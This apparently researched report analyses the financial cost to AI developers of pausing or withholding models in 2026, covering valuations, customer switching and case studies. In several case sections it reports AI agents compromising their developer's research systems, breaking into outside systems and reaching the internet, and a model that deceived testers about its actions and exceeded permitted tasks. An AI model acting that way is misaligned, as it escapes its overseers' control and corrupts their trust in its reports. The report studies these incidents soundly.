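When the Journal described lukewarm investors in October, the published figures showed Anthropic growing far faster than OpenAI. By the time CNBC reported the $15 billion, the two companies had grown at almost the same rate in the latest quarter. OpenAI was still losing far more money, yet its investors valued it 47% higher than in March. They also paid more for each dollar of revenue than Anthropic's investors did, although the two valuations may count shares differently.

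The slowdown could still have hurt OpenAI by reducing its growth. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely up from two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. The Journal blamed a muted response to GPT-6.2, according to Aktiencheck's later *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). OpenAI might have sold more if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Investors in the autumn round agreed the price before they had those figures, but investors in the next round will have them.

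Anthropic's shares fell about 3% in overnight trading after that report, and Nvidia's fell nearly 5%. Investors seem to have taken OpenAI's weak sales as a sign that all AI companies might earn less than hoped. If they had seen them mainly as good news for OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic's shares should have risen. One night's trading is weak evidence, though, especially as Anthropic's shares had just risen by about a third in a week.

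Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI put off its listing until 2027 to see first how the market received Anthropic. Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". While OpenAI stays private, it has to keep persuading a fairly small number of large investors to fund it, and any of them can refuse.

### How investors priced Anthropic's warnings

Before Anthropic's listing, commentators expected its caution to cost it money. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company has a legal duty to balance profit with other goals. RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026) argued that public investors would be less forgiving than private backers if Anthropic limited how customers could use its models.

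Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages on risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, Boston 25 News reports. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said some of its own people share this fear. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" but a question of governance.

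Anthropic and its banks sold more shares than they had planned, and at a higher price. On 10 November they set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Eight days later they increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million and sold them at $83 each. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion counting only the shares outstanding, or $1.5 trillion including shares it had promised to staff and others. The first trade, on 19 November, was at $111.50, which raised the larger valuation to about $2 trillion.

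The price fell below $83 five days later, but the explanations had little to do with safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* cites the wider fall in technology shares, high valuations and the cost of data centres. It lists sales by insiders and cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, among the remaining risks. Nine of the ten analyst firms covering Anthropic recommended buying the shares. The exception, Seaport Global, pointed to Anthropic's slower growth.

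It is harder to tell whether the warnings lowered the price at all, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. The gravest warning, that AI could kill everyone, may have given them little reason to pay less, since no other investment would be worth anything in that case either. thezvi jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would then "perform identically". The risk of lawsuits, new regulation and lost sales does give investors a reason to pay less.

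A deliberate slowdown could lower a developer's valuation by reducing its future sales. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, applied the same reasoning to slower construction of data centres, which she told The Straits Times would affect how fast Anthropic could develop, "and therefore future revenue and therefore its valuation".

A short delay should cost investors little if the company's rivals do not overtake it. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks later than planned, and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less, or some $16 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its shares have often moved by several times that percentage in a day, so a loss of this size would be almost impossible to see in the price.

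Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay, from $91.88 on the last trading day before the announcement to $121.04 four trading days later. Purchases by index funds and a recovering market may explain much of the rise, but investors probably did not expect a six-week delay to make Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers.

By the same calculation, a one-year pause that only postponed profits would reduce the company's value by about 9%. If the shares fell much further, investors would probably be expecting customers to leave for a better model and not come back.

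## How fast customers switch models, and what falling behind costs

Customers can leave a developer faster than researchers or suppliers can. According to Kahn, many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce or stop their use with little or no notice. Switching costs hold them back. These are the money, time and quality a customer loses by moving to another model, and they are close to zero for some customers and large for others.

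### What switching takes

Software developers usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to the model and receive an answer. They pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Some use a gateway, a service that offers models from many companies through one API, so switching can mean changing a single line of code. OpenRouter, the leading gateway, offers more than 400 models, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*. It charges a fee of about 5% and lets customers name a backup model that takes over if their first choice fails. Vercel and Databricks also run gateways, and the finance company Ramp says its internal router cuts its AI costs by more than a quarter.

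Changing the line of code is easy, but developers then have to test everything again, because the new model may respond differently to the detailed instructions, called prompts, that they wrote and adjusted for the old one. Small differences hardly matter in a chatbot, but a program that reads figures from invoices can break if the new model lists them in a different order.

A large company has more to redo when it switches models. A bank that checks loan applications with Claude would have to repeat its accuracy tests, get approval from its security and legal staff, and agree on what the new supplier may do with its data before it could move to an OpenAI model. Data terms can matter as much as quality. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5, its most capable generally available model when it came out in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. The company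 conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this "carries real costs for us with customers". It added privacy safeguards for business users when it released the next version in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic has also been trying to keep its customers by offering cheaper tokens to those who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. By the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, up from $10.8 billion in June, according to Sacra's profile of Anthropic. That is still less than the company's revenue for one quarter.

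Customers may find it harder to leave the company's own applications. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than half of the customers who spend at least $100,000 a year used both the API platform and one of these applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. To switch, a firm whose programmers use Claude Code and whose analysts use Claude in their spreadsheets would have to replace several tools and retrain several groups.

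But these applications can also drive customers away. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product, according to Sacra, which cites Forbes. Spellbook evidently found the move worth the trouble, for a reason unrelated to model quality.

A consumer can cancel a $20 monthly subscription and open a rival's app within minutes. The main obstacles are habit, saved projects and the app's memory of earlier conversations. Consumers matter less to Anthropic than to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August. Subscriptions, including some business plans, brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

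Many customers multihome, meaning they use models from several developers at once. A company that already has contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic can move work from one to the other without getting a new approval or adding a supplier. Multihoming makes a developer more likely to lose business suddenly, but a customer that moves most of its work elsewhere may keep its old account open.

### What the usage data show

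The most careful evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which combines daily usage figures from OpenRouter's website with records of companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. On OpenRouter, the most popular model typically kept its position for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of use, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

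Much of this turnover was between models from the same developer. The economists tracked use of each major new model and the five most popular existing ones for 20 days before and after the new model's release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The same thing happened when Claude 4 Sonnet came out, although many customers kept using 3.7.

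The economists acknowledge that this method has limits. Nobody assigned models to customers at random, so anything else that happened in those weeks could distort the result. A 20-day window is also too short to detect a switch by a company that needs two months of testing before changing supplier.

Over longer periods, customers did move between developers. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic peaked at about half in early 2025, and Google's rose to just over 40% by mid-year. In late August xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast model for programmers, and took a substantial share from both. Fradkin's preliminary study, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that use of a new model rises quickly and then settles within weeks. Soon after a rival's release, a developer that falls behind might therefore lose the customers who switch easily, and it might lose others over the following months.

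Most companies in the Azure records seem to depend on one model. The share using more than one in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but a single model accounted for over 90% of use at most of those companies. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation.

However, the only widely used models on Azure during that period were OpenAI's, so many of the companies that used several models were probably choosing among those. A company that bought GPT from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon would appear in the data to use only one developer. The data are therefore weak evidence of how many companies use several developers. OpenRouter's data have the opposite bias, because the service attracts start-ups and app makers who want to switch easily. Most of a frontier developer's business customers probably fall between Azure's and OpenRouter's in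 how readily they switch.

Customers also differ in how much they need the best model. Nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on a capability scale where the best model of December 2025 scored above 0.7. Translators used much weaker models than programmers did. A developer whose customers mainly translate text could fall some way behind the frontier before those customers noticed. Anthropic sells heavily to programmers, who adopt new models quickly, so it is more at risk if it falls behind.

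### Shares of traffic and shares of spending

Customers look more willing to switch models when usage is measured in tokens rather than dollars. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, which earns its fee when customers shop around. Summarising that data, the investor Tunguz (2025) reported that open-weight models kept a fairly steady 22–25% of traffic over the year, apart from a brief rise to 35%. Customers paid far more for closed models such as Claude and GPT, and most did not switch despite large differences in price.

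Closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. By July 2026, those of the four leading American laboratories handled only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Most of the change came from additional work that went to cheaper models, and customers were using more of the American models than before.

Share of traffic is a poor guide to revenue on Vercel's platform. Open models processed more than half of the text there in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent, Yeni Şafak reports. Customers seem to have moved simple, high-volume work to cheap models and kept paying Anthropic for the difficult work. A developer that stopped improving its models would risk losing the difficult work, because customers pay extra to have the best model do it.

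Ramp, which handles company spending and can see which AI suppliers its clients pay, counts businesses instead of tokens. By its count, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that by late summer, corporate clients' spending was growing faster at OpenAI. The advantage in winning new business had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in about four months, and neither company had paused for most of that time. Ramp's clients aren't a random sample of American companies, so the direction of its figures is more trustworthy than their size.

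### Why the age of Anthropic's models says little about lost revenue

A developer that releases no new models for six months could lose far less than 80% of its revenue, even though Anthropic earned that share from its newest models.

Suppose a developer's customers never leave and always move to its newest model within days. If it releases a model every five months, all its revenue comes from models less than six months old. If it then releases nothing for a year, none of its revenue does, though it has lost no customers. The two Sonnet releases suggest that a large part of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers like these.

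New models also bring in revenue that older ones would not, by attracting new customers and letting existing customers hand over longer and harder tasks. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Better models must account for part of that increase, so a pause could slow growth even if no customers leave.

But the retention figure is not evidence that customers are loyal. It would still be 900% if a third of them had left and the rest spent about 13.5 times as much as before.

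Anthropic also depends on a few very large customers. The five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026 and still accounted for about 21% in the third quarter, when each paid an average of about $240 million a month. Customers that large can employ people to test every new model, and some software companies can adapt an open model themselves. The maker of the coding tool Cursor did this with Composer 2.5, which it built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If one of Anthropic's five largest customers did the same, Anthropic could lose about 4% of its revenue.

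### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its best model at a few hours' notice. This is as close as the industry has come to an experiment on what customers do when a developer's newest model disappears. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, at about the same time. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to block both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off access for every customer to make sure it complied.

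The government cited national security. Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other companies' models could do the same things. Anthropic's older models stayed available. According to 9to5Mac, new sessions in Claude's applications ran on the customer's default model or on Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's top model before Fable. API requests to Fable returned an error, and Anthropic told developers to switch their programs to other Claude models.

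Fable came back on 1 July after a 19-day suspension. Public figures don't show how many of its users spent that time on Opus 4.8 and how many went to OpenAI or Google. But Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so new spending across the company exceeded any revenue lost from customers who left.

Some consumers who had bought or upgraded a plan to use Claude Fable 5 wanted their money back when it disappeared, and were ready to leave. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that many had rushed to upgrade because Anthropic had promised subscribers the model only until 23 June. The company offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June.

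Demand for Fable was weak after its return. Customers took it up more slowly than they had earlier leading models, and in Ramp's data it made up only 6% of Anthropic's API tokens in its first month. If that month began at launch, the model was unavailable for more than half that time.

The suspension is only one possible reason for the weak demand. Before it began, Anthropic had faced criticism for quietly downgrading some requests sent to Fable, as Fortune (2026) reported. The returning model had a new filter that sometimes blocked harmless requests, and subscribers could spend at most half their weekly allowance on the model, according to Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. One group of testers claimed that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter passed so many tasks to Opus 4.8, but IBTimes UK's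 *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified this.

The model was also expensive, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic planned to stop including it in ordinary subscriptions on 8 July, but postponed this to 12 July after complaints. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer said the model would return to standard plans when the company had enough computing capacity. Analysts and investors thought price and performance mattered more to clients choosing a model than political uncertainty.

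Customers had used Fable for only three days when it was withdrawn, so hardly anyone can have built a business process around it. The episode is therefore a better test of a short delay to a new release than of the withdrawal of a model that people depend on, because customers still had the models they had been using a week earlier. Anthropic suffered no visible loss of revenue. But customers knew that the government had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to end it, which might have made them more patient than they would be with a developer that chose to wait.

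The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to estimate the lasting damage by running its financial model of Anthropic before and after the government lifted the order. Its central estimate of the company's value 90 days ahead stayed near $1.1 trillion, while its pessimistic estimate rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion. On these estimates, the suspension mattered mostly because it might have lasted a long time, which would also be true of an open-ended pause.

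### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second. Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, describe this as a sharp slowdown. The slowdown looks milder in dollars, since the company added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, compared with $6.8 billion in the quarter before.

thezvi blames a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, the rules on keeping data put some companies off Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Some people also claim that businesses use less AI in the summer.

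Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52% if customers had used the models just as much, though they might have used them less at the old prices.

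A chip shortage may also have contributed, since Anthropic said that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. If so, some of the slowdown was not caused by customers preferring a rival.

The quarter is useful evidence about falling behind because Anthropic was still releasing models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. For a few months its models were less attractive than customers had come to expect, and its revenue grew more slowly but did not shrink. OpenAI added roughly $3.3 billion of revenue in the same quarter, less than Anthropic did. OpenAI seems to have won a larger share of new spending than before, without taking much of what customers already spent on Claude.

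Anthropic also seems to have recovered fairly quickly. thezvi expected a strong fourth quarter because Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available at the time, and an outside estimate from Sacra has the run rate reaching $80 billion by the end of October. Part of the increase would have happened anyway because the business was growing, but customers who had been unenthusiastic in August were evidently willing to spend more once they had a model they liked.

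A developer that paused for a year could not expect the same result, because Anthropic's weak spell lasted a few months and the company could end it by releasing a better model.

### Revenue after three, six and twelve months

A simple calculation shows how much the rate of switching matters. Suppose a developer earns $5.65 billion a month, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, and releases no new model while total spending on AI grows by 5% a month. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate grew by about 7% a month between July and October.

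Rivals need two months to bring out clearly better models. After that, the developer loses a fixed part of its market share every month. Revenue after *t* months is then

5.65 × 1.05^*t* × (1 − *s*)^(*t* − 2)

in billions of dollars a month, where *s* is the share lost each month and *t* is at least 2.

With low switching, *s* is an assumed 2%. With high switching, it is 10%, roughly the rate at which the leading American laboratories lost share of OpenRouter's traffic between mid-2025 and July 2026, if they had held nearly all of the closed models' 80% at the start.

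| Time without a new model | If it had kept its share | Low switching | High switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $6.5 billion a month | $6.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 6 months | $7.6 billion a month | $7.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 12 months | $10.1 billion a month | $8.3 billion | $3.5 billion |

In both cases, the developer earns more after three months than at the start, because the market has grown faster than its share has shrunk. After a year, low switching has reduced its revenue by 18% from what it could have been, and high switching by 65%. Its revenue keeps rising as long as it loses less than about 4.8% of its share a month. If the market did not grow, monthly revenue after a year would be $4.6 billion with low switching and $2.0 billion with high switching.

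Revenue may grow and still not cover costs. In the year from October 2026, Anthropic owes about $5.9 billion a month for compute and spends roughly another $1.9 billion a month on salaries and other costs, for a total of $7.8 billion. If few customers switched, this developer would need about ten months to earn that much.

The high rate probably overstates the loss of revenue, because customers on OpenRouter can switch unusually easily and the work they moved was mostly cheap. But the American laboratories were releasing new models throughout that period, and a developer with nothing new to offer might do worse. Real losses would also be less even than the table shows. If one of Anthropic's five largest customers left, the company would lose as much in a day as in two months at the low switching rate.

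A paused developer could slow these losses by cutting its prices, though developers of closed models have seldom done this. Demirer and colleagues found that most of these models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, even as customers moved to newer ones. A developer with idle training chips that it could use to serve customers would have more reason to cut prices.

The table covers only the period before the developer releases its next model. Customers who can leave within a day can return just as quickly, so the business that is easiest to lose in a pause is also the easiest to recover. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the technology company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because another developer can always overtake the leader. A buyer who thinks this way will try a developer's next model even after a year with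 a rival. A bank that has spent six months testing and approving the rival's model is much less likely to do so, and less likely still if it has signed a multi-year contract with the rival that includes a minimum spend.

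## What developers lost when they held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back real work in 2026. What then happened to their staff, customers and money is the closest thing to a direct test of what a developer would lose by slowing down, because bank balances and switching rates give only estimates.

| Case | What stopped, and for how long | Reason given | What continued | What followed |
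|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | General release, for about two months until Fable 5 | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Use by selected organisations; development | Run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July |
| Summer pause (OpenAI, from July) | Reinforcement learning on models due for release, for two weeks; the largest run, until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | Products, smaller runs, other research | Revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter |
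| Riskier training environments (Anthropic, summer) | Several weeks | Safety and security, after its models broke into outside systems | Products and new releases | Revenue growth slowed to 47%, for other reasons |
| September pause (OpenAI) | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model got onto the internet | Products | Run rate barely rose over the next two months |
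| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September) | The October release, for good | Deception and exceeding its instructions | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Rivals overtook GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |
| Next Claude model (Anthropic, November) | Start of pretraining, for at least six weeks | More time for safety and security | Existing models, smaller research projects | Shares rose in the first week; too early to judge revenue |
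| Pentagon dispute (Anthropic, early 2026) | No development; some military uses refused | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Everything else | More business customers than OpenAI by April, in Ramp's data |

The table includes the Pentagon dispute for comparison. Anthropic restricted what one customer could do with its models but did not slow their development.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did after it discovered on 20 July that its own AI agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also stopped using its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet,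 then decided case by case which work could restart.

OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, after early tests suggested that Astra, its next flagship model, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The company allowed work on Astra only in more secure environments and delayed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

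OpenAI was partly bound to pause, because its safety policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached this level, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The largest reinforcement-learning run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If OpenAI had held the largest run back since 20 July, it lost 39 days.

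OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the computing power the company gave to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models accounted for about a quarter of the computing power in the data before the restriction, and that the total then fell by only about 2%. Let *A* be the computing power for Astra-class models before the restriction and *B* the power for all other models. The increase of 0.172*B* for other models offset 85% of the decrease of 0.592*A* for Astra-class models, so 0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, and *B* is about 2.9 times *A*.

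Hardly any chips in this part of OpenAI's research stood idle because of the August restriction. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active researcher was higher in August than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. Researchers who mainly wanted a lot of computing power therefore had little reason to leave.

These figures are limited because they come from OpenAI, cover one week and leave out pretraining. The week's fall also started from a low level, because the July shutdown had already sharply reduced reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining Astra work was for testing safety measures. An hour of computing on an older model probably also does less for the next frontier model than an hour on Astra would have.

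OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The higher figure is 0.15% of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. This expense comes from working more safely and continues after the pause.

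The pause did not stop OpenAI from ordering more capacity either. *Pacing our model development*, an OpenAI newsletter, announced in the same issue that the company had joined a data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio.

There was little sign that customers had left. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and by 11 September it had stopped selling new $200 subscriptions because demand was so high. Siddiqui notes that existing subscribers kept their access and that cheaper plans and the API stayed open. A short delay may even have concentrated demand at launch by making customers wait.

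OpenAI gave up some sales when it released Astra, because it let only a handful of partners use the model's most advanced cyber features. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees selling AI for defence against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much revenue the restriction cost it. The restriction lasted longer than the training pause, and customers were more likely to notice it.

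### Eleven days in September

The second pause, which began on 20 September, also covered OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. That may have been the more disruptive part, because in mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human in OpenAI's research organisation. Researchers presumably still had weaker models, but they went without the best ones for 11 days.

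During its pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, some of which let agents reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it fixed these weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October.

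OpenAI announced its pause on 25 September, five days after it began, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). It disclosed the restart on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Anyone relying on these statements would have thought for four weeks that the pause was continuing, without knowing when it would end.

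That makes the episode a slightly better test of how investors react to an open-ended pause than its actual length suggests. OpenAI was trying to raise money during those four weeks. It raised less than it wanted, but investors' reported worries were about other things. Customers kept the same models throughout, so they had little reason to care how long the pause lasted.

The summer pause was even harder for outsiders to react to. OpenAI announced the two-week stop on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. Its own researchers must have known about it, but customers, investors and rival recruiters hadn't heard about it while it was under way.

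OpenAI has said that it expects to "hit pause" again. The two stops took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. A researcher might easily put up with either stop but become frustrated if pauses took up a third of every summer. By late August, disruption from the first stop had already lasted well beyond the official two weeks. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said that things were "very far from everything running back to normal" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*).

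The best-known people to leave OpenAI around this time had worked on safety, and those who resigned wanted more caution, so their departures don't support the claim that ambitious researchers leave when a developer pauses. But at OpenAI's usual rate of turnover, only about half a percent of its staff would leave in 11 days, so a small increase could easily go unreported.

### The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

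In the third case, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell to customers through ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

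OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out.

By the time GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, OpenAI's rivals had overtaken its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on some measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the scores at launch as 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. The new model put OpenAI back ahead of Google but not Anthropic.

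It did better on other tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also cut its price per token by 20%. This and the model's greater efficiency reduced the cost of an average task on the Artificial Analysis index from $6.24 to $4.00, so OpenAI would earn about a third less unless customers used the model more.

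OpenAI's sales after this decision were the weakest in any of these cases. At the end of November, its run rate was nearly 20% below target, which implies a shortfall of about $1 billion a month.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra can explain only part of this shortfall. Its replacement arrived 47 days after 1 October, so customers were without either model for at most that long. Suppose that OpenAI lost share for all 47 days and that releasing Astra would have prevented the whole loss. At the rates used earlier, 2% of share a month for customers who switch slowly and 10% for those who switch quickly, withholding it would have lowered revenue by about 3% or 15%. The larger figure would explain most of the shortfall, but it assumes that business customers switch as fast as the bargain hunters on OpenRouter.

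The other explanation, a muted response to GPT-6.2 Astra, may be partly a result of the pauses. If OpenAI had trained without interruption in July, August and September, GPT-6.2 Astra might have been better or come out sooner. The loss from a training pause reaches customers months later, when it is hard to separate from everything else that affects a model's quality.

On the other side of Jain's trade-off, releasing a model that misreports its own actions could have driven away customers, especially the businesses that would have let it work unsupervised. Nobody can say how those losses would have compared with the sales OpenAI gave up.

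### Anthropic's held-back models and training

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations. It kept developing the Mythos line while withholding the preview, which may be why Axios still thought OpenAI's August decision could be the first of its kind. Two months later Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 restricted.

Anthropic's business boomed during those months, and its fundraising in May suggests that investors did not see an unreleased model as lost income. They may have seen it as proof that Anthropic was ahead, in which case holding it back was partly advertising. A developer doesn't get this benefit if its rivals already sell a model that is as good.

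The organisations that had access could use the model and report problems with it. Anthropic therefore learned from customers while it waited, unlike a company that stops a training run.

The second case is less well known. After OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic and Meta each discovered that their own models had broken into outside systems. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. These environments are sets of tasks, often with simulated software, on which a model practises during reinforcement learning.

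Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, but the pause can't be the main reason, because customers were judging models it had trained before the pause.

The delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run is the only one of these training pauses that was planned rather than prompted by a security incident. That makes it more informative in principle, but almost the only evidence of its effects is the rise in Anthropic's share price during the following week.

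### The Pentagon dispute as a comparison

Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. By holding to its principles, Anthropic risked losing a large customer and any contractor that feared the label.

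Anthropic grew quickly after the refusal. In April it passed OpenAI for the first time in the number of business customers among Ramp's clients, and its second-quarter revenue grew by more than 140%. Most of this growth would probably have happened without the dispute, because Anthropic was selling popular coding tools and businesses had begun to spend much more on AI. But the figures do rule out that the refusal badly damaged the company as a whole.

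The evidence on hiring is only indirect. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which suggests that some of them thought more highly of the company after it held back. But Anthropic was already an attractive place to work because it was growing fast and its valuation was rising.

Even if the dispute did win Anthropic customers and recruits, it provides little evidence about the effects of a slowdown, because customers who admired the refusal did not have to wait for a new model, and recruits did not have to wait to build one.

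### Why these are weak tests

The pauses in training were all short. A developer could lose its researchers, compute and investors to rivals during a year-long pause and still lose almost none of them in 11 days.

The slowdowns were also partial. OpenAI moved chips from Astra to other models, and both companies kept selling to customers. Only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits on Mythos and on Astra's cyber features directly reduced what the companies could sell. The clearest disappointment in revenue followed one of these decisions, probably not by coincidence, but one case is too few to show that withholding a model costs more than pausing training.

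Booming demand could hide quite large losses. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter. If the summer pause cost it $200 million, or 2% of that quarter's revenue, growth without the pause would have been about 53%. Nobody could detect a difference that small when growth had been 18% the quarter before.

Difference in differences is a common way to account for a changing market. It subtracts the change at a company that didn't pause from the change at the one that did, which removes anything that affected both. From the second quarter to the third, OpenAI's growth rate rose by about 32 percentage points while Anthropic's fell by about 98. The difference is about 130 points in OpenAI's favour, as if the pause had hugely increased its growth.

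That answer is absurd because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is a suitable comparison. Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer, and it had just had an exceptional quarter that it was unlikely to repeat. OpenAI cut its prices in July and launched a popular model in September. There are only a handful of frontier developers, each with its own launches and accidents, so there may be no good comparison company.

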